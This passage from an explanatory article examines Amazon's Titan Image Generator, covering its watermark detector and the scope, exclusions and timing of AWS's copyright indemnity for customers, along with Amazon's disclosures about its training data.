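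The Zhejiang method, the attack with the best-documented success rate, needs only finished images, so an attacker could have used it on Titan even if Amazon had kept the detector private. Secrecy would also have made Amazon less likely to hear about the problem and given users no reason to doubt a high-confidence result. On this evidence Amazon was right to open the detector, though *WRATH* shows that doing so had a real downside. Companies may also have less choice in future. Jiang and colleagues point to a California law, due to take effect in 2026, that requires major AI developers to provide detection tools. A watermark that is secure only while attackers can't query its detector would be a poor fit for such a law.

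## What the copyright indemnity covered

Amazon also gave Titan's customers an indemnity, a contractual promise to defend them against certain legal claims over generated pictures and pay the resulting costs. The main promise had no upper limit on payment, but it had seven exclusions, and a customer who removed the watermark could lose this protection.

### Two promises

In the December 2024 service card, AWS described two indemnities. The first covered intellectual property claims over the outputs of generally available Titan models, and was the only one AWS called "uncapped". The second was AWS's standard indemnity for its services, which covered claims about the Titan models themselves and the data used to train them.

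Suppose an illustrator sees a retailer's Titan-generated advertisement that closely resembles one of her drawings. She could sue the retailer for copying the drawing, which is a claim about the output, or argue that Amazon had no right to train Titan on her work and that the retailer is liable for using the result, which is a claim about the service and its training data. In *Announcing new tools and capabilities to enable responsible AI innovation*, posted the day of Titan's preview, AWS said it would defend such a lawsuit and cover any judgment or settlement.

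### Who had cover, and for what

AWS (2026) sets out the output indemnity in section 50.10 of its Service Terms. The edition dated May 11, 2026, seven weeks before Titan's retirement, covers the customer and its employees, officers and directors, but doesn't mention the customer's clients. If an advertising agency made a picture with Titan and its client was sued for publishing it, the client would apparently have to seek help from the agency.

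The indemnity applies when a third party alleges that an output infringes or misappropriates its intellectual property rights. Because an allegation is enough, AWS would have to defend customers even against weak claims. The wording covers more than copyright, but probably not complaints that a picture defames someone or misuses their face. In the service card, AWS made customers responsible for following laws on biometric privacy and digital replicas when they generated or altered pictures of people.

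AWS pays any final judgment or settlement, with no cap on damages. The agreement gives the customer no other remedy for a claim covered by the indemnity, so a retailer that had to withdraw a campaign probably couldn't recover the cost of the wasted posters from AWS.

In return, the customer must:

- give AWS prompt written notice of the claim;
- let AWS control the defense;
- keep and hand over enough records for AWS to judge whether the customer qualifies;
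- cooperate reasonably, at AWS's expense.

AWS can settle as it sees fit, but it needs the customer's written consent first, which the customer can't unreasonably withhold.

The duty to keep records is easy to overlook. According to the service card, Bedrock does not store customers' prompts or pictures, although customers can save both in their own AWS storage. A customer who never did so might struggle to show, two years later, what it had typed or that Titan had made the picture. The watermark could help show that Titan made it, but because the watermark can be forged, as described above, it would be weaker evidence than a saved prompt and output.

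### The exclusions

| AWS owes nothing if | Example |
|---|---|
| The customer's inputs infringe someone's intellectual property rights | Uploading a picture copied without permission |
| The customer interferes with filters, fails to enable available filters and tools, or disregards instructions | Wording a prompt to get around a filter |
| The customer's use breaches its agreement with AWS | Using Titan for a purpose AWS prohibits |
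| The infringement would not have happened without the customer's fine-tuning or other changes to the model | Fine-tuning on another company's illustrations |
| The claim arises after the customer receives notice to stop using the output | Running an advertisement after a warning |
| The customer knows, or reasonably should know, that the output may infringe | Publishing an obvious copy of a famous painting still in copyright |
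| The claim alleges that using the output infringes a trademark or related right | Adopting a generated logo that resembles a competitor's |

AWS had the same seven exclusions in its terms of August 8, 2025.

Fine-tuning did not automatically end the indemnity. If a kettle maker fine-tuned Titan on photographs of its own kettles, and the model then copied someone else's landscape image into the background, AWS should still have had to defend the customer against the claim, as long as the unmodified model would have done the same. That could be hard to prove. The obvious test is to run the same prompt through the unmodified model, but most customers have been unable to do this since Titan was retired.

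The exclusions for filters and for breach of the agreement have no such causal test. Read literally, they mean a customer could lose its cover even if its misconduct had nothing to do with the alleged copying, though a court might read them more narrowly. Titan's built-in filters were always on, so a customer could hardly have failed to enable them. The phrase "disregard instructions" is vaguer. AWS told customers in the service card to evaluate outputs for their use case, so it could have argued that it didn't have to pay if a retailer published hundreds of pictures without anyone looking at them.

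The exclusion for warnings is also loosely worded. AWS doesn't specify who has to send the notice, so a letter from the artist's lawyer may count. The wording doesn't clearly protect a customer who stops using the picture at once and is sued anyway, since that claim still arises after the notice. The exclusion is probably meant to deny cover for continued use, and a customer who wanted to stay covered would have been wise to take the picture down and tell AWS immediately.

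The indemnity's lack of trademark coverage is a large gap for a product like this. AWS listed advertising, branding and product design among Titan's uses, and in all three a picture can easily come too close to another company's logo or packaging. Titan's safeguards were designed to reduce the risk of copying well-known characters, and AWS gives "a boy playing with Simba" as an example of a request that Titan should refuse. But a customer whose picture infringed a trademark anyway would have had to pay for its own defense.

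### Removing the watermark

AWS's Service Terms forbid customers and their users to "modify, tamper with, remove, obscure, or otherwise alter" the watermarks, metadata and digital signatures that identify an output as AI-generated, and give Titan Image Generator as the example. The indemnity section of those terms doesn't mention watermarks, but one of its seven exclusions is for breaching the customer's agreement with AWS, which includes the Service Terms. So a customer who removed Titan's watermark gave AWS a ground for refusing to defend them, even in a lawsuit unrelated to the watermark.

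AWS could face an objection if it relied on this. The exclusion applies when the customer's "use" of the AI service breaches the agreement, and someone who downloads an image and later alters it in another program is arguably no longer using the service, though the terms don't settle the point.

The ban also has no exception for ordinary editing, so a designer who lost Titan's Content Credentials just by resizing a picture could be in breach. Denying cover for that would be harsh, and AWS may never have intended to, but a cautious customer would have kept the original file.

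The ban was in the terms by August 2025 at the latest. Whether it applied when Titan launched is unclear.

### A retailer's advertisement

Suppose a retailer types "a red kettle on a farmhouse table in morning light" and publishes the result as an advertisement, and a photographer sues, saying the ad copies her picture. The retailer used the standard model, had never seen her photograph, left the watermark in place and saved its prompt. It forwards the complaint to AWS the same week and takes the advertisement down.

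The indemnity covered this kind of case. AWS would take over the defense and pay the photographer if she won or settled, however large the sum. If the kettle's manufacturer also sued, alleging that the picture showed its trademark, the retailer would have to handle that claim itself.

If the retailer had also uploaded a rival's artwork as a reference image and the rival sued, AWS could refuse to help on the ground that the retailer's own input infringed the rival's rights. AWS could probably also argue that the retailer should have known the output might infringe. Titan made such uploads easy, since version 2 could follow the layout of a reference image or borrow the style of up to five examples.

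The exclusion applies only if the input infringes, so it would not apply if the retailer had licensed the artwork for this use or if the copyright had expired. It isn't limited to lawsuits by the owner of the input. Read literally, it could also remove cover for the photographer's claim, because the output she complained about came partly from an infringing upload, even if her picture and the rival's artwork had nothing in common.

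### When the cover applied

Accounts from the day of the preview disagree about whether the indemnity covered Titan Image Generator. Gizmodo reported that Swami Sivasubramanian of AWS told the re:Invent audience that it would also apply to the model, and VentureBeat reported that Amazon had extended it to the model. But in its own post that day, AWS listed eight services with copyright cover, including four other Titan models but not Titan Image Generator.

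AWS's list is the better evidence. VentureBeat also reported that the indemnity applied to other companies' models on Bedrock, such as Claude 2, but every service on the list was Amazon's own. Sivasubramanian may well have meant that the indemnity would begin once the model left preview. This would fit AWS's later terms, which limit the indemnity to "generally available features", offer previews "as is" and cap AWS's total liability for a preview at what the customer paid for it over the previous twelve months. If similar terms applied in 2023, customers who used the preview had no indemnity for its outputs. They may not have gained it later for images they had already made.

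Cover for Titan Image Generator therefore probably began no earlier than the model's general availability in April 2024, although it is unclear exactly when AWS added it to the list. The model had cover by August 2024, when ETCentric's *Amazon Rolls Out New Upgrades to Its Titan Image Generator* quoted TechCrunch as reporting that the policy protected customers if version 2 reproduced a copyrighted training example.

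AWS kept the model on the list after retiring it. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded a version dated August 20, 2026, seven weeks after the shutdown, that still names Titan Image Generator. AWS had just edited that sentence to add other services and could have deleted Titan then. ConductAtlas' *Generative AI indemnification exclusions* shows that the terms still contained the exclusion for infringing inputs on October 2, but doesn't show the list of services.

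Titan's staying on the list matters because customers can go on publishing its pictures, and someone may sue over one years after it was made. AWS doesn't specify whether the terms that apply are those in force when the customer made the picture or when the claim arrives. It is also debatable whether a retired model still has "generally available features". The sensible reading is that the indemnity still covers pictures made while the model was on sale, since otherwise AWS would have little reason to leave it on the list.

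### What Amazon disclosed about the training data

Customers couldn't judge how likely Titan was to copy someone's work, because Amazon revealed little about its training data. Amazon said at launch that it trained the model on a "diverse set of datasets" covering a "broad range of domains", according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Finally Releases Its Own AI-Powered Image Generator*. The company declined to say where the data came from, or whether the creators had given permission or been paid.

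Amazon's later descriptions of the training data don't quite match. When version 2 came out in August 2024, Amazon told TechCrunch only that the data was a mix of proprietary and licensed material, according to PetaPixel's *Amazon Releases Second Version of its AI Image Generator With More Controls* (2024). Four months later, the service card added open-source datasets and publicly available data. The difference matters to artists because a license implies that somebody gave permission, while "publicly available" may mean only that a picture was on a website. Amazon may have changed the data or just described it more fully.

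AWS's *Generative AI Development Disclosure* gives slightly more detail, but covers the company's AI services as a whole. It says that AWS may train on web-crawled data and that its datasets may contain "rights-protected material". It also mentions removing duplicates, which can stop a model from reproducing pictures that appear many times in its training data. The document names no dataset, doesn't mention Titan Image Generator, and gives the amount of data only as a range from thousands to trillions of data points. It is therefore consistent with Titan having been trained on copyrighted pictures without permission, but doesn't establish that it was.

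### Who gained from the indemnity

The indemnity moved much of customers' legal risk to Amazon, which was better placed to control it because only Amazon could choose and filter the training data. Having to pay for copying also gave Amazon a financial reason to prevent it. Most of the exclusions fit this reasoning, since customers control their own uploads and fine-tuning. The trademark exclusion fits less well, because an unwanted logo could come from Amazon's training data just as a copied photograph could.

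Artists got much less from the indemnity than customers did. The Catalyst Online's *Amazon upgrades its AI image generator*, apparently a repost of TechCrunch's article, says AWS offered the indemnity "in lieu of transparency", and notes that details of training data can lead to lawsuits. Artists did not learn from the indemnity whether Amazon had used their work, and they received no payment for that use. An artist still had to discover a copy, sue and then win or settle. They might face Amazon's lawyers instead of a small retailer's, but their one advantage was that Amazon could certainly afford to pay.

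The output indemnity would have been no use to an artist whose work helped train Titan but never reappeared in a recognizable form. The watermark could not help her either, because it linked an image to Titan but not to the images Titan was trained on.
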